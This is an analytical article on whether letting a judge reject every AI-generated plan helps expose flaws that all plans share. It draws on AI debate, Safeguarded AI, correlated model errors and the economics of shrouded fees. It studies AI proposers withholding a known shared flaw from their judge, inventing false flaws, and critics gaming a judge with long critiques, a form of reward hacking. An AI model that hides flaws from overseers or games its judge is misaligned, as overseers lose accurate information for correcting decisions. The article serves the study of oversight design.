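# Reject-all and status-quo options for judges choosing among AI-generated plans

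## What does it mean to let a judge turn down every plan?

A reject-all option is a judge's right to turn down every plan. The judge may be a person, a committee or an AI system. The plans come from proposers, which here are AI systems rewarded according to the judge's decision. Without this option, the judge faces a forced choice and has to pick one of the submitted plans, however poor they are. The option means that a winning plan must not only beat its rivals but also meet an absolute bar, a standard that doesn't depend on how the plans compare. It is called a status-quo option when rejecting every plan leaves the present arrangement in place. Tenders and some elections have long had such rules. They matter for AI because several proposals for using advanced systems safely have models compete to offer plans, and one plan can be better than another even though both have the same defect.

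Eric Drexler, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, described one such arrangement, the open agency model, as an alternative to the usual picture of a single agent that plans and acts on its own goals. In his model, generative models (systems that produce varied outputs in response to prompts) propose plans, critics help people choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules. One large model could fill several of these roles. Drexler writes that "most outputs are discarded", and adds in a footnote that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. Both remarks concern individual plans, and he gives no rule for the case where every plan is bad.

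### Two plans and one backup

Suppose a hospital's patient-record system is failing, and two AI systems each propose a replacement. Under Plan A, the hospital buys a commercial product and finishes by spring. Under Plan B, it adapts free software, which costs less but takes until autumn. Both plans copy every record in one go and rely on the hospital's nightly backup if the copying goes wrong. Nobody has ever tried restoring that backup, and the nightly job's success message shows only that it wrote some files.

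If the two plans are worth *a* and *b* with a working backup, and the expected loss from a bad backup is *L*, the judge compares *a* − *L* with *b* − *L*. The difference is *a* − *b*, so the judge picks the same plan whether or not they know about the risk.

This holds only if the flaw harms both plans equally. If plan B kept the old system running alongside the new one for a month, a bad backup would do it less harm, so the flaw would affect the comparison. The flaw would also affect the comparison if one proposer added a test restore to its plan, because the plans would no longer share the flaw.

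For example, if keeping the old system is valued at 0, plan A at 10 and plan B at 8, and *L* is 12, the plans are really worth −2 and −4. A judge who is forced to choose between them correctly picks plan A, but the hospital ends up worse off than if it had kept the old system.

### Four rules for the same choice

Forced choice is the simplest rule. The judge cannot reject every plan under it, so only the other three rules need to specify what happens after such a rejection.

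Under a bare reject-all rule, the judge may refuse both plans, but nobody has specified what happens next. The hospital might keep struggling with its old system, or the regional health authority might impose its standard product. The proposers might submit revised plans, or an AI judge might hand the decision to the hospital's head of IT. These outcomes differ greatly in value, so the judge has to guess what refusing is worth. Economists call what the judge gets by taking none of the offers the outside option, and a sensible judge rejects every plan when the best one is worth less than that. With *L* at 5, plan A is worth 5, which looks acceptable if the alternative is the old system. It looks poor if the alternative is a second round that would bring back the same plan with a tested backup, worth 9 after subtracting 1 for the delay.

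A judge's outside option can become more attractive even when the bids stay the same, as happened in a funding contest at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) is an interview with David Dalrymple, known as davidad, who was then running a programme there. He was about to choose a team to develop specialised machine learning, but he told colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody. He now expected many of the capabilities the money was meant to buy to arrive soon without it, and the quality of the applicants had little to do with his reasoning. ARIA stopped the contest shortly before applications closed.

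The hospital could instead put the old system on the list as a named candidate. The judge then ranks three entries, and everyone knows where a rejection leads. With *L* at 12 the old system wins, 0 against −2. With *L* at 5 plan A wins, and the hospital goes ahead with a backup that nobody has tested. So a comparison with the status quo stops a shared flaw only when the flaw is bad enough to drag the best plan below the present arrangement. (If the old system leans on the same backup to the same degree, *L* comes off all three entries and cancels again.)

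With a fixed threshold, by contrast, the hospital writes down before seeing any plan that no replacement goes ahead unless someone has restored a full backup onto a clean machine in the past thirty days. Both plans fail, whether *L* is 12 or 5. But a threshold catches only the problems the hospital thought of. If it had written "no more than four hours without access to records" instead, both plans could have passed on paper by assuming that the backup works. The threshold also doesn't determine what happens when every plan fails, so the hospital has to add a fallback or a new round. A new round is likely to be productive here, because the proposers know exactly which test they failed.

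### A threshold that asks for a proof

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a December 2022 draft by davidad, sets the most demanding fixed threshold in this literature. People and AI systems would together build a formal model of the world. Stakeholders would use the model's language to state what they want and, above all, what they want to avoid. A learning system would then search for a policy. A model checker (a program that verifies mathematically how a system can behave) would have to prove bounds on the policy's performance against those requirements, and good results in trials could not replace that proof.

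The standard is deliberately coarse. davidad hoped for a set of measurable features of the future that would make existential safety very likely if all of them were kept near zero. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie relay his analogy that someone who understands nothing about music can still protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

In this architecture, a solver picks a compromise among the candidate policies. Stakeholders then review reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, and decide whether to deploy it by a weighted vote or something similar. This review gives them a status-quo option in addition to the fixed threshold.

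What happens after a "no" depends on the part of the design. If one of the scheme's basic assumptions turned out to be false, davidad expected people to find out before deployment, so the worst result would be a failed attempt. Kolly and Segerie also describe a later stage at which people can delete a malfunctioning policy and repeat the earlier steps. The compromise depends on a "disagreement point", the outcome against which the solver measures each party's gain. In a 2023 roadmap for a prototype, Turan, Collins and colleagues report that davidad's code for two parties set this point at "random dictator", where one party drawn by lot decides alone. The solver looks for the deal with the largest product of gains over that point, so the choice of point affects the deal even when every party accepts it.

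davidad added a note in March 2024 calling the draft largely outdated and sending readers to Safeguarded AI, his programme at ARIA. That programme began with the aim of building agreement that powerful AI should go into use only through a verifiable "gatekeeper". It has since moved away from this. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Ammann, who took over from davidad as director, also reports that the programme has moved £18 million, first set aside for machine learning, to tools for formal modelling and proof. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. ARIA is therefore still paying for the machinery of proof-checking, but a gate that every powerful system must pass is no longer what the programme is working towards.

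The new thesis bears on the four rules in two ways. First, a specification may cap the probability of harm relative to what would have happened had the system done nothing, so the fixed threshold is measured from the status quo. Different definitions of that baseline can give quite different results. Second, for automated control, Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with one certificate covering their combined behaviour. The engineers design the fallback together with the rule that triggers it, which is more than a bare reject-all rule provides.

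Ammann also accepts that as proofs grow larger, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Likewise, even a flawless proof that every hospital record survives the move doesn't show that the records are safe if it assumes that backups always restore, because the hospital's backup may be unreadable.

### What the proposers know

A judge who sees two plans, neither of which mentions the backup, could be in any of three situations.

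The proposers may know about the flaw and be able to fix it. Suppose both have noticed that nobody has tried restoring the backup, and a test would take a day. Either could tell the judge and add the test to its plan.

Proposers may also know about a shared flaw but be unable to fix it. Suppose the backup opens only with software from a company that has closed, and no other copy of the records exists. A proposer that reports this lowers the value of both its own plan and its rival's, and has no repair to offer. If the judge can reject everything, both proposers may lose the contract. Whether a proposer can still benefit from reporting the flaw depends on the rejection payoff, which is what a proposer receives when the judge rejects every plan.

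It is also possible that neither proposer knows about the problem, because both read "backup completed" in the hospital's logs and checked no further. A reward can't make a proposer disclose something it doesn't know, but it can encourage the proposer to investigate, which is a separate task that takes extra resources. The judge can also bring in a critic, a system that submits no plan and is rewarded for finding flaws in other systems' plans. But if the critic learned from much the same material as the proposers, it may interpret the log line the same way.

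### How often models make the same mistake

How worrying the last situation is depends on how often separately built models fail together. Drexler asks for diverse proposers and critics. Measurements suggest that using models from different companies, a seemingly easy way to get that diversity, provides less of it than one would hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It uses the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. On the first leaderboard, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On the second, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random guessing. Models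 from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more with each other, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and, where they had the data, shared architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They compute

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}},$$

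where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show, so that 0 means no more overlap than chance. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. The overlap rose with accuracy.

Those models are now old. In September 2026, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) reported on 38 models, including GPT-5.6, that each answered the questions of ten benchmarks five times. Its correction for chance has the same form but a stricter baseline, estimated for each question from the other 36 models, so a wrong answer that nearly every model gives mostly counts as chance. Even with this baseline, the excess was 0.167 among the pairs whose ordinary writing was most alike in its sequential patterns (measured with a compression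 program) and 0.086 among the pairs least alike. The least similar pairs thus had about half the excess, though Tieman and Markou leave open whether choosing dissimilar models makes a system of several models work better. For a judge with two plans, the stricter baseline probably understates the problem, because an error that every model tends to make is still in both plans.

Forecasting is a little closer to planning than multiple choice is. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, though I would not rely on the size of those figures.

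 Two sound forecasters who both gave 20% to something that then happened are wrong together without sharing any defect.

None of this research tested plans. Goel and colleagues used multiple-choice questions because methods for comparing free text are still unsettled, and an unstated premise about a backup would not appear in a list of answer options. They did test judges on free text. Nine models graded written answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after allowing for the graded model's accuracy. The mechanism Kim and colleagues point to is that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one. An AI judge that also takes "backup completed" at face value can therefore see no reason to reject both hospital plans, even when it is allowed to.

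## Does the right to reject every plan make it pay to expose a shared flaw?

Suppose one of the hospital's two proposers does notice that nobody has ever restored the backup. A small game shows when that proposer would gain by telling the judge. The game is only an illustration and doesn't come from the literature.

### The exposure game

Suppose two proposers submit plans with the same flaw. If nobody mentions it, the judge picks one plan, and a given proposer wins with probability *p*. The winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 0. If the judge rejects both plans, each proposer gets the rejection payoff, *r*.

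Exposing the flaw carries no direct penalty and leads the judge to reject both plans with probability *k*. Otherwise the ranking doesn't change, because the flaw harms both plans equally. Each proposer knows its own *p* and cares only about its own payoff. There is one round, and nobody can repair the flaw before the judge decides.

A silent proposer expects to get *p*. A proposer that exposes the flaw gets *r* with chance *k*, and is back in the original contest the rest of the time. Its gain from speaking is therefore

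$$kr + (1-k)p - p = k(r-p).$$

The proposer gains from exposing a shared flaw only if it would rather see both plans rejected than take its chances in the contest. The value of *k* affects the size of the gain or loss, but not whether it is a gain or a loss.

Say that plan A's proposer has a 70% chance of winning and plan B's has 30%, and that the judge rejects both plans 80% of the time after hearing about the backup. The gains from exposure are then:

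| Rule | Plan A's proposer (*p* = 0.7) | Plan B's proposer (*p* = 0.3) | Either of two equal rivals (*p* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice (*k* = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject-all option, rejection pays 0 | −0.56 | −0.24 | −0.40 |
| Reject-all option, rejection counts as a draw (*r* = 0.5) | −0.16 | +0.16 | 0 |

### When the judge has to pick a winner

Under a forced choice *k* is 0, so a proposer gains nothing by exposing the shared flaw. In practice, it also loses some of its limited space, which it could have used to attack its rival, and any such loss makes silence the better choice. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) finds the same in a market model, where even a tiny cost of disclosure makes silence by every seller the only equilibrium whenever silence is profitable.

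Much of the research on AI debate uses a forced choice. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents to argue before a human judge, each trying to maximise its chance of winning. In the paper's example, Alice suggests a holiday in Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which helps her because an American needs no passport for Alaska. If she had suggested Fiji, the same remark would have counted against both trips and not helped her.

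In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) model a judge who must choose one of two agents. The judge announces in advance a rule that gives each agent a probability of winning for every pair of arguments, and the two probabilities must add up to 1. They measure a rule's error by how much the judge loses when the worse agent wins. For the hospital, the loss from wrongly picking plan B over plan A is 2, whether or not the backup works. A rule that always picks plan A therefore has no error, even when plan A is worse than keeping the old system.

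Some debate designs still force the judge to choose between two sides. In one format from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two models, instructed not to concede, defend opposing statements for three rounds before a judge decides the winner. Other designs ask the judge to assess an answer on its own merits. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, a proposer offers one solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge marks it correct or incorrect. The proposer and the critic can both win or both lose.

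### When only winning pays

If the judge can reject every plan but proposers are still rewarded only for winning, *r* is 0 and the gain from exposure is −*kp*, a loss for any proposer with a chance of winning. Adding the option alone therefore gives previously indifferent proposers a reason to stay silent. The loss grows with *k*, so the more reliably the judge acts on bad news, the more reason proposers have to withhold it.

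The right to reject also gives the rivals a shared interest in avoiding rejection. Under a forced choice, their payoffs always add up to 1, so what one gains the other loses. After a rejection, they add up to 0. In general, exposure changes their combined payoff by *k*(2*r* − 1), which is −0.8 here.

Irving and colleagues had a related worry that rewarding both debaters whenever both seemed honest would weaken their rivalry, and that the two could then collude by telling lies that fit together. Proposers who want to avoid a rejection don't need to collude to keep quiet about a shared flaw, because neither can gain by exposing it, whatever the other does.

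A judge might instead give the proposer credit for exposing the flaw, which would break the assumption that exposure leaves the ranking unchanged. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to pick whichever agent said "the most useful true thing". They also want judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance and shows that it is justified. A proposer could meet both standards by saying that nobody knows whether either plan is safe, because nobody has restored the backup.

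Under a forced choice, this kind of credit makes it advantageous to expose the flaw, although the hospital may end up with the worse plan because that plan's proposer was more candid. Under a reject-all option with *r* at 0, the credit seldom affects the outcome. Even if plan B's proposer were certain to win whenever the judge went ahead after the exposure, with *k* at 0.8 it would win 20% of the time, compared with 30% if it had said nothing.

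### When a rejection counts as a draw

The result changes if a rejection is worth half a win. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could give Alice any score from −1 to 1 and give Bob the negative of her score. They want to discourage gambling. A losing debater has a reason to gamble, for instance by misleading the judge, much as a Go player who is behind may start a large fight. The same scale would also allow a rejection to score 0 for both debaters, halfway between a win and a loss, which is equivalent to setting *r* to 0.5 when a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0.

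Plan B's proposer now gains 0.16 by exposing the flaw, because doing so turns a probable loss into a probable draw. Plan A's proposer would lose 0.16 by exposing it, so it keeps quiet. The judge needs to hear about the flaw only once, so only the weaker side needs to know about it.

Rivals who each have a 50% chance of winning gain nothing by exposing a shared flaw, however, which is awkward for debate training. Irving and colleagues want the two agents to be about equally strong, which they note is easy to arrange by using the same model for both. One copy may still happen to write a weaker plan, but its motive to expose the flaw is small if the contest is close.

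Draws also reward a proposer for inventing a flaw. The gain follows the same formula, with *k* now the chance that the judge believes the false claim. If plan B's proposer can get a sound pair of plans rejected 30% of the time, it gains 0.06 by trying. Exposing a real flaw gains a proposer more than inventing one only to the extent that the judge can tell the two apart.

Some evidence exists on how well AI judges do this, but it comes from debates with a critic and a single solution. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on code and logic problems, with the weaker model in each pair judging the stronger one. In three pairs, adding a critic made judges accept wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often, and they rejected right answers about as often as before. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. Those judges tended to summarise the critic's objection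 without checking it, and the critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Training can make false alarms worse. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model both to solve maths problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. The critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver did not win. In early runs the critiques grew longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain real errors.

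Raising *r* above 0.5 would give proposers a reason to expose a shared flaw even when they are evenly matched. But at *r* = 0.8, both of the hospital's proposers would prefer a rejection to the contest, and would prefer it just as much if their plans were sound.

A result about competing AI systems leads to the same threshold. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that a user can do about as well with several misaligned systems as with one perfectly aligned system. The main condition is that some weighted sum of the systems' utilities, with no negative weights, comes close to the user's own. Proposers that care only about winning can't meet this condition when the judge ought to reject both plans. Each values its own plan at 1 and a rejection at 0, so no such weighted sum ranks rejection above either plan.

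If rejection counts as a draw, a weighted sum can rank it above one plan but never above both. Ranking it above both requires an *r* of more than 0.5. But a fixed *r* is the same whether or not the backup works, so a sum that correctly favours rejecting two flawed plans also favours rejecting two good ones. The guarantee holds only if the proposers' payoffs depend on whether the plans are good.

### Does the weaker proposer know it is behind?

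A draw gives the weaker proposer a reason to expose a shared flaw only if it correctly estimates that it is likely to lose. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested such estimates in 60 debates on policy questions between ten language models. After each speech, every debater privately rated its chance of winning. Since one side's win is the other's loss, the average should have been 50%. It was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances above 75%.

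A proposer that believes it has a 72.9% chance of winning expects exposing the shared flaw to lower its score by 0.18, even if rejection counts as a draw. This is true even if the proposer is actually the weaker side. Exposure would benefit it, by its own estimate, only if rejection scored more than 0.73, but the rivals would then have a strong shared interest in having every plan rejected.

Telling models their odds reduced their overconfidence. When Prasad and Nguyen had models debate copies of themselves and told them they had exactly a 50% chance of winning, their average estimate of that chance started at 50% and rose only to 57.1%. A judge could therefore try showing proposers a provisional ranking before asking about flaws. It is less clear whether a model would accept that it was losing, because the only odds the models were given were even.

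Those models, which included o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old now, but later work on agents also reports overconfidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that Gemini agents, asked after finishing their tasks, put their chance of success at 77% when the real rate was 22%. Asking the agents to look for bugs in the work tended to give the most accurate estimates. The agents were estimating their chance of completing a task rather than of beating a rival, but a proposer that overrates its own plan will probably overrate its chance of winning too.

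The estimates matter because models seem to act on them. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) describes an experiment in which models decided whether to attempt a series of tasks when failure carried a penalty. Their choices were roughly rational given their estimates of success, and their results depended mainly on how accurate those estimates were.

Training might avoid this problem. A system that learns from rewards doesn't need to state its odds correctly if it learns to expose flaws in the kinds of contest it usually loses. But it has to recognise those contests. If it exposed the flaw every time against an equal rival, its gains when behind would cancel its losses when ahead, and training would not favour exposing the flaw over staying silent.

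### Other reasons to speak up

A proposer may also care about the hospital. Let *b* be the value it places on avoiding the flawed plan, measured in wins. The gain from exposure becomes *k*(*r* + *b* − *p*). If rejection scores 0, plan A's proposer exposes the flaw only if *b* is more than 0.7. If rejection counts as a draw, *b* only has to be more than 0.2, so even a favourite with a modest concern for the hospital might report the flaw.

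Collina and colleagues explain their result with a similar example. Several medical AI systems each favour a different company's drugs, but all of them also prefer better treatment when other things are equal. Averaging their preferences cancels the commercial biases and leaves the shared preference for better treatment, but win-only proposers have no such shared preference.

We don't know whether a concern like this would survive training that rewards only winning. Kenton and colleagues prompted models to be misaligned and found that training still made their answers more accurate, so the reward overrode the prompt. In that case the reward improved the models' behavior. A reward for silence might override good intentions in the same way, but the experiment didn't test that, and a prompt may be easier to override than a disposition from earlier training.

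Fear of discovery is a weaker motive than it seems. Suppose the judge would find the flaw unaided with chance *d*, and would then reject both plans as often as if a proposer had reported it. The gain from exposure becomes

$$k(1-d)(r-p).$$

If plan A's proposer thinks there is a 50% chance that the judge will discover the flaw anyway, its loss from exposing the flaw falls from 0.56 to 0.28 when rejection is worth nothing. If discovery is certain, the loss is 0, but it never becomes a gain, because the proposer is only telling the judge what the judge would learn anyway. The same is true if the proposer expects its rival to expose the flaw. Fear of discovery will make a proposer expose the flaw only if the judge treats a proposer that kept quiet worse than one that came forward, for instance by fining it or barring it from resubmission.

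### The case that an absolute bar invites candour

The best argument for letting the judge reject every plan is that exposing a shared flaw achieves nothing otherwise. If the judge has to choose one of the plans, even a proposer that cares deeply about the hospital can't protect it by revealing that they all share a flaw. The right to reject them all makes that information useful, so anyone who wants the right decision has a reason to provide it.

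Economic theory adds a case in which selfish parties also tell the truth. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises a result by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts about parties who can prove what they say. If, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known, the only equilibrium is full disclosure.

The reject-all option with draws can meet this condition. If the backup is bad, plan B's proposer benefits if the judge knows, because a draw is better for it than a probable loss. If the backup works but the judge doubts it, plan A's proposer benefits from removing those doubts so the contest can go ahead. Requiring proof also guards against false alarms, since there would be no evidence for an invented flaw.

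The argument therefore works only if at least one proposer knows about the flaw, can prove it, and expects to do better from a rejection than from the contest. When only the winner is rewarded, no proposer meets the last condition. Both rivals want the judge to choose one of the plans, even though they disagree about which, so neither wants the judge to learn about the backup.

A suspicious judge can make up for some of this by treating silence about the backup as a bad sign and rejecting both plans unless someone shows that the backup works. But to do this, the judge has to know that backups matter. Milgrom and Roberts conclude in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that competition can reduce a decision-maker's need for this kind of knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Two proposers that both lose from a rejection don't have opposed interests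 about revealing a shared flaw, which is where the judge most needs help.

Rejecting every option that falls below a fixed standard can fail to draw out information even when the flaws aren't shared. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, half the buyers of two competing drugs refuse both unless one is more likely than not to work well, yet neither company reveals how well its own drug works. Full disclosure becomes possible if each company can also publish results about its rival's drug, because bad news about one drug doesn't hurt the other. With a shared flaw, however, a proposer that proves the rival plan's backup is useless also proves that its own is.

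## Do competing sellers reveal a defect that all their products share?

Economists have studied this question most closely in consumer markets. Rival banks, hotels and printer makers often sell products with the same hidden cost, such as overdraft fees or expensive ink. These costs often stay hidden even though buyers can refuse to buy and any seller could warn them. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) cites a 2003 finding that only 3% of printer owners claimed to have known the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

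### Warning a rival's customers

Gabaix and Laibson use a hotel example to explain why sellers stay silent. Suppose a room costs Hilton $100 to supply, and guests who haven't thought about extras spend another $20 on things like parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing. Competition then pushes the advertised price down to $80. A rival called Transparent charges $100, includes the extras, and warns travellers about Hilton's charges.

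A traveller who has heard the warning books at Hilton for $80 and avoids the extras by, say, bringing a mobile phone. If avoiding them is $10 worth of trouble, she is still $10 better off than at Transparent. Teaching customers about the extras therefore makes those customers less profitable for Hilton without bringing them to Transparent, which Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing".

The result depends on what share of buyers are unaware. A hotel can charge the full $20 for extras and sell them only to unaware guests, or charge $10 and sell them to everyone. Hiding the charge is therefore more profitable when the share of unaware guests exceeds the cost of avoiding the extras divided by their highest price, which here is 10/20, or one half. With fewer unaware guests, hotels charge $10 and disclose the price.

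The same curse could arise in the hospital example. If plan B's proposer warns that nobody has tested the backup, the hospital might have its own staff test it at a small cost, fix whatever they find, and then choose plan A. The warning would then help the hospital but not the proposer that gave it. This happens only when the judge can work around the flaw. Otherwise, the warning may lead the judge to reject every plan, which requires a different model.

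### The Shrouding Condition

Heidhues and colleagues study an additional charge that buyers can't avoid. Two or more firms sell the same product. Each sets an up-front price and an additional charge, and decides whether to reveal the additional charges. Revealing them is free, and if one firm does, every buyer learns every firm's additional charge. If no firm does, buyers choose as though the up-front price were the whole price.

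Because each customer also brings in the hidden charge, firms compete for customers by cutting the up-front price. If they can cut it far enough, they give away everything they earn from the hidden charge and make no profit by staying silent about it. They do profit from silence if there is a price floor, a level below which the up-front price can't go, and they reach it while still making money on each sale. Heidhues and colleagues give two examples of such floors. American law in effect stops mutual funds from paying new investors to join. A credit card company could pay people to take its card, but the extra customers would tend to take the money and use a different card.

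With a floor of this kind, whether firms stay silent depends on six quantities:

- *v* is what the product is worth to a buyer.
- *u* is the buyer's outside option, the value of buying nothing.
- *c* is the firm's cost of supplying one unit.
- *f* is the price floor.
- *a* is the largest additional charge a firm can impose.
- *s* is the firm's share of sales when every firm stays silent.

Silence by all the firms is an equilibrium if each of them meets the Shrouding Condition:

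$$s(f+a-c) \ge v-u-c.$$

The left side is what a firm earns by staying silent, which is its market share times its profit per sale. The right side is the most it can earn by revealing the charges. Informed buyers will pay at most *v* − *u* in total, so a firm that reveals the charges can win the whole market by lowering its total price to that level, earning *v* − *u* − *c* per sale.

Buyers who hear the announcement learn which firm is cheapest, but they also learn that every product costs more than they thought, and they may decide not to buy at all. Slightly undercutting its rivals isn't enough to keep these buyers, so the firm has to cut its price further.

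### Why a better outside option makes silence easier

Suppose *v* is 10, *c* is 5, *f* is 5 and *a* is 4, and four firms have equal shares. A silent firm earns ¼ × (5 + 4 − 5) = 1. What it could earn by revealing the charges depends on the buyers' outside option:

| Outside option (*u*) | Profit from silence | Most a firm can earn by revealing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | A firm reveals |
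| 3 | 1 | 2 | A firm reveals |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Break-even point |
| 4.5 | 1 | 0.5 | All stay silent |

When *u* is 4.5, buyers buy because they expect to pay 5 for something worth 10, a gain of 5. They actually pay 9 and gain only 1, less than the 4.5 they would have had by walking away.

The outside option appears only on the right side of the condition. Unaware buyers don't realise that walking away would be better, so improving their alternative doesn't reduce the profits of silent firms. It does reduce what an honest firm can earn, because informed buyers demand a better deal. Once *u* exceeds 5, even unaware buyers prefer the alternative, and the firms sell nothing. In the example, then, a better alternative protects buyers when it is better than the product appears to be, but makes it easier for firms to stay silent when it falls just short of that.

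If revealing the charges is free, there is also an equilibrium in which firms reveal them, because once one firm does, the others lose nothing by doing the same. Any cost of revealing them removes this equilibrium, because rivals that expect a firm to reveal the charges compete on the full price and leave that firm no profit to cover the cost.

### Products that informed buyers would refuse

Silence is most stable when the product isn't worth its cost. Suppose the price floor is 3 and the outside option is worth 6, with everything else as before. Informed buyers would pay at most 4 for a product that costs 5 to supply, so a firm that reveals the hidden charges can't make a profit at any price and does best by selling nothing. If it stays silent, it earns ¼ × (3 + 4 − 5) = 0.5. With a hundred equal firms, each would earn only 0.02 by staying silent, which is still more than the zero it would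 earn by revealing the charges.

This matches the exposure game when proposers get nothing after a rejection, because a proposer who reveals the shared defect ends the contest for everyone, including itself. Buyers who already know about the charges don't lead firms to reveal them either, because those buyers stay away and firms keep selling to the others.

A better product in the same market can have a similar effect. In the model of Heidhues and colleagues, informed buyers choose a superior product with no hidden charge, while unaware buyers choose an inferior one because it looks cheaper. If a firm explained the hidden charge, its customers would switch to the superior product, on which competition leaves no profit. Every firm therefore stays silent, no matter how many firms compete and even if it sells mostly the superior product.

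Heidhues and colleagues apply this to mutual funds. Cheap funds that track a market index have been available since the 1970s, but the number of actively managed American funds rose from 426 in 1975 to 7,223 in 2012. This fits the model if active funds are worse value after fees, which many economists believe and some dispute. Heidhues and colleagues also treat the lack of warnings from small active funds as evidence that these funds are worse value. That inference depends on the assumption that warning investors is cheap and effective.

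### When sellers do speak up

If a product is worth buying at an honest price, more competition can lead a firm to reveal the hidden charges. In the first example with *u* at 4.5, eight equal firms would each earn 0.5 from silence, the same as from revealing the charges. A ninth firm would reduce the profit from silence to 0.44, so one of them would reveal the charges. Informed buyers also help. They don't buy while the charges are hidden, which reduces the silent firms' profits, and a firm that reveals the charges can win them over. With four firms, one will reveal the charges once more than half the buyers are informed.

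A limit on the hidden charge works the same way. If a regulator capped it below 2 instead of 4, each of the four firms would earn less than 0.5 from staying silent, so revealing the charges would be more profitable. Even a cap too high to have this effect would save buyers money, because the up-front price would stay at its floor.

A firm may also reveal the hidden charges on the inferior product because it earns more from the superior one. If it can supply the superior product more cheaply than anyone else, it makes a profit on it, and it reveals the charges when that profit is larger than its share of the profits from silence. Vanguard, which mostly sells index funds, has spent decades telling investors about fees. But its profit margins are low, and in 1999 it spent only $8 million on advertising while managing $442 billion. The hospital's closest equivalent to Vanguard might be the company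 that maintains the old record system, which would keep its contract if the judge rejected both plans.

Quality differences between the rivals can also matter. *Excessive Competition for Headline Prices* (Inderst and Obradovits, 2016) considers buyers who compare products by quality per dollar. Suppose two products have qualities of 20 and 10 and full prices of $16 and $9. The better product offers more quality per dollar, 1.25 against 1.11. If both firms hide $4 of the price, buyers see $12 and $5, and the worse product appears to offer more, 2 against 1.67. The better firm then loses customers because of a hidden charge that both firms impose. Inderst and Obradovits find that the better firm has enough reason to reveal the charge if consumer protection also limits how much firms can hide.

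Their example matters for the hospital because a shared flaw cancels out only if the judge compares plans by benefit minus cost. If both plans leave out the same cost, a judge who ranks them by benefit per pound could pick the wrong one, and the proposer who loses as a result has a reason to point out the omission.

A difference between rivals also matters in *Obfuscation and Rational Inattention* (2024), a model in which two firms can make their prices hard to read and buyers choose how much effort to put into understanding them. The equilibrium with unclear prices disappears if one firm looks considerably more attractive from the start, or if the information is easy enough to obtain.

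Sellers also reveal good news that applies to all their products. Heidhues and colleagues show that some firm always tells buyers about a feature they don't know of but would gladly pay the full additional charge for. The news doesn't deter buyers, so a firm can announce it and win the market with a slightly lower price.

Hiding a defect fails if all buyers are fully rational. Such buyers assume that a firm hiding its charges has high ones, so the firm does better to reveal them. Gabaix and Laibson find that every firm does so in equilibrium. But these buyers, like a suspicious judge, have to know what to suspect.

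### Experiments with human sellers

Normann and Wenzel (2019), in *Shrouding add-on information*, tested a simplified version of these models on 182 people in Düsseldorf. All of them played sellers, and a computer played buyers who always bought at the lowest price. In each of 15 rounds, the sellers set a price between 0 and 10 and chose whether to reveal the extra charge or hide it. They saw these choices only as A and B, so that nobody would avoid hiding the charge because it sounded dishonest. Hiding it earned a seller an extra 10 per sale if every seller in the market did the same, and nothing extra otherwise. Revealing it earned an extra 5 per sale whatever the others did.

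Some participants faced new rivals each round, and others kept the same ones throughout. Pairs of sellers often hid the charge, but groups of four seldom did:

| | Two sellers | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Choices to hide, new rivals each round | 73% | 15% |
| Choices to hide, same rivals throughout | 73% | 29% |
| Markets where every seller hid, new rivals each round | 56% | 0% |
| Markets where every seller hid, same rivals throughout | 62% | 7% |

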